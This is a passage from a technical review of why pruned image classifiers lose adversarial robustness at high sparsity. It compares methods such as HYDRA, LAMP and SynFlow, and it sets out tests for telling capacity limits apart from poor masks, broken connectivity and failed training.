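There is some evidence that sparsity can increase robustness. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) trained sparse networks to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches when the training images are photographs. On one image collection, the sparse network was up to 25 points more accurate than the dense one under attack. On another, the advantage almost disappeared at the highest attack strength. However, the training was mainly meant to help networks cope with new styles, and one of the dense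 networks had only 15.67% accuracy in the setting with the 25-point gain. Sparsity may therefore help a network that has little robustness but not one that adversarial training has already made robust.

### Images near the decision boundary

In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras and colleagues also examined which images a network gets wrong after pruning. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the dense network's prediction. The size of this perturbation estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary. They also compared the dense and pruned networks' predictions on the unperturbed images.

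The images that only the dense network classified correctly had mostly been close to the decision boundary. When each was paired with an image that both networks classified correctly, it was the closer of the two in 89% to 96% of pairs, depending on the network. Pruning also corrected some of the dense network's mistakes, and these images tended to lie near the boundary too. Pruning a ResNet-18 to 90% sparsity with ADMM changed the classification of 3.7% of the test images from right to wrong and of 5.0% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only about 1.3 points.

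These results suggest that moderate pruning shifts the boundary slightly. This can also lower robust accuracy, because an image just over 8/255 from the boundary becomes vulnerable if the boundary moves a little closer. Whether clean or robust accuracy loses more points depends on how many images lie very close to the boundary and how many lie about 8/255 from it.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain HYDRA's losses. Before pruning, the ResNet-18 in the benchmark classified 79.3% of images correctly when clean and 46.9% under attack, so about 32% of the images were correctly classified but within 8/255 of the boundary. If their distances are evenly spread, each 1/255 of distance covers about 4% of the images. Moving the boundary about 2/255 closer to every image would then lower both accuracies by around eight points. HYDRA's network lost 7.1 points of clean accuracy and 8.1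 points of accuracy under attack. PwoA's corresponding losses of 5.0 and 20.5 points don't fit a uniform shift.

The amount of robustness lost also depends on the size of the perturbation. When Piras and colleagues plotted accuracy against perturbation size for the benchmark's best networks, HARP was the most accurate for small perturbations, FlyingBird usually was around 8/255, and HYDRA was for large ones. Clean accuracy is the point on each curve where the perturbation is zero, so whether robustness fails before clean accuracy can depend on the attack limit chosen.

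The distances don't show why the boundary moved. Images near the boundary are the easiest to lose, whether the cause is a lack of parameters, a poor mask or a different training run. Isolating the effect of pruning would require a baseline of two dense networks trained from different starting values, which would presumably also disagree mostly on images near the boundary. The measurements cover only 90% and 95% sparsity, and at 99% the boundary may change too much to be described as a small shift.

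### Where decline turns into collapse

A network can be far from collapse even at 99.9% sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger used HARP to prune a ResNet-18 to this level, leaving about 11,000 weights. Between 99% and 99.9% sparsity, its clean accuracy fell from 80.25% to 63.99%, and its robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 50.36% to 39.39%. For VGG16, clean accuracy fell from 78.50% to 59.13% and robust accuracy from 48.71% to 37.36%. Both networks kept between 75% and 80% of each accuracy, and neither accuracy clearly failed first. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust figures by several points.

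For HARP on CIFAR-10, robustness therefore falls steeply only beyond 99% sparsity. With MAD and magnitude pruning, the steep decline starts at lower sparsity. The differences are large enough that no single sparsity threshold applies to all three methods.

Robustness can also collapse while a network still classifies many clean images correctly. PwoA's VGG16 comes close to this at 99% sparsity, with 58.4% clean and 15.4% robust accuracy. Schmolli and colleagues' spiking network, after magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity, had 44.9% clean accuracy but only 9.2% robust accuracy, less than it would get by always giving the same answer.

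When a network collapses completely, its clean and robust accuracies become equal, as in the smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. Sehwag and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 when they used ADMM to remove 99% of the weights of MobileNet-v2, a network already designed to be compact. Its clean and robust accuracies were both 10.0%. HYDRA left the same number of weights and reached 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust accuracy, so the ADMM-pruned network had enough weights to do better but failed to train.

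Sehwag and colleagues found similar cases with MixTrain and CROWN-IBP, which train a network so that a computer can prove, for many images, that no perturbation within a limit changes the network's answer. On SVHN, they used MixTrain on a convolutional network with 2.46 million parameters. At 95% sparsity, which leaves 123,000 weights, magnitude pruning gave 19.6% clean and 19.6% provably robust accuracy, the same as always guessing the most common digit. HYDRA reached 74.8% and 53.7% with as many weights. At 99% sparsity, which leaves 24,600 weights, both pruning methods collapsed under MixTrain, but the same architecture trained with CROWN-IBP still reached 56.3% and 42.8%.

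At 99% sparsity, a smaller network with 210,000 parameters keeps about 2,100 weights. On SVHN, it collapsed with both kinds of training and both pruning methods, possibly because it had too few parameters. But on CIFAR-10, with the same number of weights, it still reached 34.6% clean accuracy and 29.5% provably robust accuracy when trained with CROWN-IBP and pruned with HYDRA.

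## Equal parameter counts, different robustness: what else fails

When two networks have the same architecture and the same number of surviving weights but one is much more robust, the less robust one had enough weights to do better. Experiments have found large differences between such networks, which come from which weights survive, how they are spread over the layers, and the values they start training from. These comparisons don't show whether the more robust network would improve with more weights.

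### Choosing which weights survive

Sehwag and colleagues pruned one adversarially trained VGG16 in several ways and also trained sparse VGG16s from scratch. The dense network has 15.3 million parameters, so every network in the last column has about 153,000. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, both on CIFAR-10. The third row averages the results from four kinds of random starting score.

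| How the weights were chosen | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| Magnitude | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| Learned scores, random start | 75.1 / 45.0 | 72.8 / 42.3 | 65.9 / 36.6 |
| Learned scores, started from the weights (HYDRA) | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

"From scratch" means that the network was already sparse at its first update and inherited nothing from a dense one. Sehwag and colleagues don't explain how they chose its mask, which was probably random. Its weights also started from random values, and it may have had less training, since the pruned networks went through the data about 200 times in total. The 17-point gap between the first and last rows at 99% sparsity therefore mixes at least three causes.

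The other three rows are easier to compare because those networks all inherited weights from the same dense network. At 99% sparsity, the choice of mask changed robust accuracy by up to 7.6 points. The two searches that learned scores used the same objective and differed only in the scores' starting values. With random starting scores, the gradients were much smaller throughout the search, which converged slowly and to a worse mask, with robust accuracy five points lower.

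The mask found by HYDRA is good even before fine-tuning. With 99% of the weights removed and the rest left unchanged, the VGG16 had 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy. Magnitude pruning had lower accuracy even after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The difference was larger on SVHN, where magnitude pruning gave 50.4% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy after fine-tuning at 99% sparsity, and HYDRA gave 84.3% and 46.8%.

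Finding such a mask takes a fair amount of data. When Sehwag and colleagues learned the scores from a small number of training images, the result was barely better than magnitude pruning. Robust accuracy rose significantly only when they used about 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. This fits the idea that a mask can hold useful information about the data, but more images would also give a better estimate of which weights matter in general.

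### The same small network, trained from scratch or pruned

A sparse network trained from scratch may do badly because of its mask. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* avoids this problem by comparing dense networks. It uses filter pruning with ADMM to shrink a wide, adversarially trained network to the shape of a narrow one, then compares the result with a network of the same shape trained from random values. In the table, width 1 is the narrowest network of each type, and the pruned networks all started at width 8. Both the ResNet and LeNet, a small, early convolutional design, are used on CIFAR-10.

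| Width | MNIST, scratch | MNIST, pruned | LeNet, scratch | LeNet, pruned | ResNet, scratch | ResNet, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 97.3 / 92.2 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 52.3 / 31.9 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 98.3 / 93.9 | 55.0 / 33.3 | 62.2 / 35.4 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.4 / 43.2 |
| 4 | 98.2 / 91.4 | 98.9 / 94.3 | 65.0 / 36.3 | 70.5 / 37.9 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 |

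The narrowest MNIST network has about 13,000 weights and the same shape as the smallest network of Mądry and colleagues, which gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training. This shape failed again when trained from scratch, but a pruned network of the same shape withstood attacks with the same limit of 0.3 on 92% of the test images.

This undermines the best empirical match for the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke placed the jump in robust accuracy on MNIST near 200,000 parameters, but a robust network exists with about a fifteenth as many parameters. The jump seems to mark the size at which ordinary training began to succeed. This does not refute the law, because nobody has shown that the small network fits its training data below the noise level.

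Weak attacks don't seem to explain the result. Some networks look robust only because their gradients mislead the attacker, and perturbations made for a different network then fool them more often than perturbations made for them directly. But perturbations made for three larger MNIST networks fooled the small one less often than those made for it directly. The small network's robust accuracy was 92.3% under a different attack, by Carlini and Wagner.

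The small network can also sometimes learn when trained from scratch. A further test combined seven ways of drawing the starting values with three optimisation schedules, with ten training runs for each combination. In 19 of the 21 combinations, average accuracy stayed at 11.35%, the share of MNIST test images that show a 1. With the optimiser Adam and one common way of drawing the values, one run in ten succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy. If the other nine runs stayed at 11.35%, the successful one reached about 95% and 88%. With Adam and uniformly distributed values, the averages were 78.86% and 70.47%, which would require at least eight successful runs in ten.

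The paper first attributes the failure at width 1 to a lack of capacity, but later describes the constant answer as a saddle point. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, but its slope is exactly zero, so gradient-based training can get stuck there. The saddle-point explanation fits these runs much better.

Good starting values alone did not reliably prevent failure. Narrow MNIST networks that started with values inherited from a wider network still failed at width 1. At width 2, they succeeded with values from width 8 but failed with values from widths 4 and 16. Training the wide network first and shrinking it during adversarial training worked far more reliably. Wang and colleagues found that inheritance can also help in the other direction. A large network that started from the weights of a pruned one became more robust than the same large network trained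 from scratch.

None of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and at width 4, pruning from width 8 gained only half a point of robust accuracy over training from scratch. Failed training can therefore explain the whole collapse on MNIST but only a few points on CIFAR-10.

### Spreading the weights over the layers

Magnitude pruning becomes considerably more robust if some layers keep a larger share of their weights than others. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, introduced a cheap way to choose these shares, called LAMP. It sorts the weights of each layer from smallest to largest and gives the $u$-th weight the score

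$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v\ge u} w_v^2}$$

LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger ones in its layer. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network until it reaches the desired sparsity. Within each layer, LAMP removes weights in the same order as magnitude pruning, so it changes only the share of weights each layer keeps.

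Suppose one layer has the weights 3, 2 and 1, another has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and we want to keep three of the six. A single magnitude cut-off keeps 3, 2 and 1 and removes the whole second layer. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.31 and 0.07 in the first layer and 1, 0.10 and 0.09 in the second, so LAMP keeps 3, 2 and 0.3. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so every layer keeps at least one weight.

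Lee and colleagues derived the score from a bound on how far pruning can change a network's output. For a fully connected ReLU network, removing weights from one layer changes the output by at most

$$\frac{\lVert W-\widetilde W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}\;\prod_{j}\lVert W^{(j)}\rVert_F$$

where $W$ holds that layer's weights before pruning, $\widetilde W$ holds them afterwards, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product runs over all layers and is the same whichever layer we prune, so what matters is how much a layer changes relative to its own size. In tests on clean images, LAMP was more accurate than four other ways of distributing the zeros, including equal sparsity in every layer.

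Piras and colleagues added LAMP to magnitude pruning of robust networks on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Network and method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, magnitude alone | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-18, magnitude with LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG16, magnitude alone | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG16, magnitude with LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

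At 99% sparsity, LAMP improved the ResNet-18 by almost seven points without adding any weights. That put it within two points of HYDRA, which finds its mask by searching over adversarial examples but prunes every layer equally. Between 90% and 99% sparsity, the magnitude-pruned network lost 9.7 points without LAMP and 5.2 with it. Nearly half of the decline therefore came from using the same sparsity in every layer, or at least from something LAMP corrects.

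Piras and colleagues suspect that HARP and FlyingBird lead their benchmark because both optimise the sparsity of each layer. They also note that Heracles, on which HARP builds, improved both ADMM and HYDRA in this way. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in dense networks, where removing weights from the last stage improved robustness but removing them from earlier stages harmed it.

### Layer collapse and how to avoid it

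Layer collapse occurs when pruning removes every weight in a layer. No gradient can then reach the earlier layers, so training can't repair the damage. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues examined why a layer collapses while plenty of weights remain elsewhere. A network with $N$ weights in $L$ layers could in principle be pruned to $L$ weights, one per layer, without emptying a layer. For a 16-layer network with 15 million weights, that is about one weight in a million. Most pruning methods cause a collapse long before this point.

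Pruning methods differ in which layers they empty of weights first. Random pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer, so the smallest layer is the first to lose them all. Magnitude pruning before training tends to empty the widest layers, because standard initialization gives them smaller weights. SNIP and GraSP, which score weights using gradients, empty the largest layers first.

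The gradient-based case follows from a conservation law. These methods score a weight by multiplying it by the derivative of some measure of the output with respect to that weight. In a ReLU network, raising all of a hidden unit's incoming weights by 1% has the same effect as raising all its outgoing weights by 1%, so its incoming and outgoing scores have the same total. In a simple fully connected network, every layer therefore has the same total score, apart from biases. The law holds exactly for one family of scores and roughly for those of SNIP and GraSP.

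If one layer has 10,000 weights, another has 100, and each has a total score of 100, the average score is 0.01 in the large layer and 1 in the small one. Pruning the network to 100 weights in a single step could remove the large layer entirely. If we instead remove 9,000 weights from the large layer and compute the scores again, the two layers still have equal totals, so the large layer's average rises from a hundredth of the small layer's to a tenth. When the large layer is down to 100 weights, the averages are equal, and both layers shrink together from then on.

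SynFlow repeats this process many times. It scores each weight by its contribution to the total strength of the paths from input to output, using only the sizes of the weights. All its scores are positive, and Tanaka and colleagues prove that repeated pruning with positive scores of this kind never empties a layer unless that is unavoidable. When they pruned a VGG16 before training on CIFAR-100, only SynFlow, of the methods they compared, reached the theoretical limit without a collapse. Iterative magnitude pruning also avoids collapse if it proceeds in small enough steps. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that training between the steps makes the squared weights follow a similar conservation law.

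Layer collapse can't explain most of the losses in robust networks at 99% sparsity. HYDRA removes the same fraction of weights from each layer, so no layer ends up empty, and nearly all the networks in the benchmark stay well above the 10% accuracy they would get by always giving the same answer. Pruning could still do milder damage, because the first layer of a 99% sparse ResNet-18 keeps only 17 weights, and all information about the image must pass through them to reach the rest of the network.

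A layer can also let signals through but distort them. The condition number of a layer is the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch an input, so a high value means the layer amplifies some directions far more than others. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* penalizes high condition numbers when training sparse networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity, this method reached 81.3% clean accuracy, compared with 74.5% for HYDRA and 71.6% for MAD. It also improved robust accuracy over other methods at the same sparsity. The whole training procedure differs between these methods, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the condition number.

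### Adding zeros without removing weights

Pruning both creates zeros and lowers the number of weights. Widening a network while masking it to keep the number of weights constant separates these two effects. Golubeva and colleagues tested several ways to widen a network without adding weights. Splitting each weight matrix into a product of two smaller ones lowered accuracy from the outset, and widening every other layer while narrowing the rest hardly helped. Random masks, fixed before training, worked best and gave most of the benefit of a wider dense network on ImageNet.

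The simplest example is a network with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights, trained on MNIST. That is enough weights to fully connect a network with five hidden units, but less than 1% of the possible connections in one with 640. Accuracy peaked at 80 to 160 hidden units. The best networks kept over 80% of the small last layer's weights and had most of their zeros in the large first layer, consistent with the LAMP results.

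Networks with linear activations also improved with width. Such networks can only compute linear functions, so Golubeva and colleagues conclude that greater expressive power is not the whole reason for the gain. But a network with only five hidden units can't compute every linear function from 784 pixels to ten classes, so some of the gain could still come from greater expressive power. On larger data sets, the gain was greatest for small networks that had not reached 100% training accuracy. Widening stopped helping at about the width where training accuracy began to fall.

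Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, applied the same method to robustness. They used a one-hidden-layer network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 started at a quarter of its normal width, with roughly 0.7 million weights. They widened each network with a fixed random mask, and in other experiments added layers instead. They then tested the networks with noise on the weights, blurred and otherwise degraded images, and adversarial attacks including PGD.

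As the networks became wider and sparser, robustness first rose, then fell at extreme sparsity, where clean accuracy also fell. Adding layers caused problems sooner than adding width. VGG networks had trouble converging once only about 10% of the possible weights remained. ResNets had less trouble, presumably because their shortcuts carry signals past a badly connected layer. Timpl and colleagues attribute the decline to loose connectivity between layers, which makes training harder.

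They conclude that pruned networks lose robustness because of reduced capacity, not sparsity. Zeros alone did no harm over a wide range of sparsities, so they infer that the harm comes from having fewer weights. This is reasonable for moderate sparsity, but at extreme sparsity their own networks lost robustness with the number of weights unchanged. The argument also leaves out other things that pruning changes, such as the values of the surviving weights and how the mask depends on the data.

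At extreme sparsity, networks with the same number of weights can differ in capacity. The one-hidden-layer network for MNIST starts with 128 hidden units and about 102,000 weights, and the widest version has 32,768 hidden units with the same number of weights. If both layers lose the same share of their weights, one possible connection in 256 survives. A hidden unit then has about three inputs on average, but the chance that it connects to any of the ten outputs is below 4%. The other 96% of hidden units and their incoming weights can't affect the answer, which leaves only about 5,000 useful weights. It is therefore hard to tell whether robustness fails because of poor connectivity or too few parameters, since poor connectivity itself reduces the number of useful parameters.

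In pruned networks, counting nonzero weights overstates the size of a badly connected network. A mask taken from a trained network should waste fewer weights than a random one, because a weight whose signal never reaches the output can't lower the loss.

The study's evidence on adversarial attacks is weaker than its evidence on noise and blur. Timpl and colleagues mention no adversarial training and don't state how large their perturbations were. All the normally trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* had less than 1% robust accuracy at the usual limits on perturbation size. Robustness gains among such networks, measured under a possibly weaker attack, may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. A direct test would be to widen an adversarially trained network while keeping the number of weights fixed, using a better mask than a random one.

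### What different masks can memorise

Masks from trained networks also let a sparse network memorise more. Kumar and colleagues compared several pruning methods at equal sparsity and measured what share of a noisy training set each network could fit. In one experiment, they labelled 30 random points in 30 dimensions by coin flip and averaged the results over 250 networks and data sets. In another, they added heavy noise to images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but kept the correct labels. A third used a small convolutional network on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

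In all three, iterative magnitude pruning left networks that could fit more of the training set than those left by SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, which prune before training. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that training puts into the mask, which they include in their effective parameter count.

They also tracked a network's correlation with label noise, which has to be large in the proof of the law of robustness. They trained a small network to imitate another network whose outputs they had perturbed with random noise. During each round of iterative magnitude pruning, training raised the correlation with this noise and removing weights lowered it again. The correlation kept recovering for about nine rounds, until about 10% of the weights were left, and then decayed.

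These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. A mask from a trained network may also be better connected or easier to train, which would let the network fit more data even if the mask held little information about the particular examples. One could test this by learning the mask on one set of random labels and then training the surviving weights on another. If the advantage disappeared, it must have come from information about the original labels.

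Other evidence suggests that methods which prune before training gain little from choosing which individual weights to keep. Golubeva and colleagues cite a study by Frankle and others that found random masks did as well as these methods when each layer kept the same number of weights. According to Kumar and colleagues, the same methods improve steadily if the dense network gets some training before they choose the mask. Both findings concern clean accuracy. Kumar and colleagues did not measure robustness, and a network that fits more noise isn't necessarily smoother.

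### Telling the explanations apart

The test accuracy of a pruned network is compatible with almost any of these problems. Measurements during training would separate them better.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Low robust accuracy on the training images with every mask, starting point and optimiser | More weights or a weaker attack |
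| Poor mask | Gradients reach every layer, but another mask of the same size does better | A different mask |
| Broken connectivity | The same answer for every image, and gradients of exactly zero before the break | Restoring a few weights at the break |
| Failed optimisation | A loss stuck near that of a constant answer, while some random starts succeed | Another start, optimiser or learning rate |
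| Too little training | Low accuracy on the training images that is still rising at the end | More passes through the data |

The first column does not list underfitting because every cause in it leads to underfitting. Low robust accuracy on the training images shows that a network underfits, but not which of the five causes is responsible. High robust accuracy on the training images with low robust accuracy on the test images would rule out all five, because the network would have fitted its training data robustly but failed to generalise.

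A network that gives the same answer for every input has equal clean and robust accuracy. This can happen because its connectivity is broken or because optimisation failed. The narrow MNIST networks were dense, so they had no missing connections, and some random starts succeeded. Failed optimisation is therefore the remaining explanation for them. Either cause is possible for the MobileNet-v2 that ADMM reduced to 10% accuracy. Checking whether any gradient reaches its first layer would show whether its connectivity is broken.

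The sparse VGG16 that Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch reached 34.4% clean and 24.6% robust accuracy, so its predictions clearly depend on the image and the path from input to output isn't completely blocked. The narrowest ResNet trained from scratch did much better, with 57.2% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy, even though the VGG16 had 500,000 extra training images. If the ResNet has a sixteenth of the normal number of channels, it has only about 45,000 parameters, less than a third as many as the VGG16. The two experiments differ in architecture, training and attack, but the comparison suggests that scattering a few weights over a very wide network can waste most of them.

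A poor mask is the best-supported cause where HYDRA or LAMP beats plain magnitude pruning. One could test whether the particular weights matter, or only the number left in each layer, by shuffling a good mask at random within each layer and retraining the network. If robust accuracy stayed the same, only the number per layer would matter. The networks with the original and shuffled masks would both have to start from newly initialized weights, because shuffling also destroys the match between the mask and the inherited weights.

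Too few parameters is the hardest cause to establish, since a single success with another mask or starting point refutes it. The results for the narrowest ResNet come closest to establishing it. Pruning networks 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as wide down to this width gave nearly the same accuracy each time, between 37.8% and 38.0% robust and between 64.2% and 64.5% clean. Pruning to twice this width raised robust accuracy to about 43%, again nearly regardless of the starting network. We would expect this if size sets the limit. The narrowest network is large enough to classify clean images, since it reached 84.2% clean accuracy with normal training. But all the pruned versions came from the same method and had the same proportions between layers, so a different shape with 45,000 parameters might still do better.
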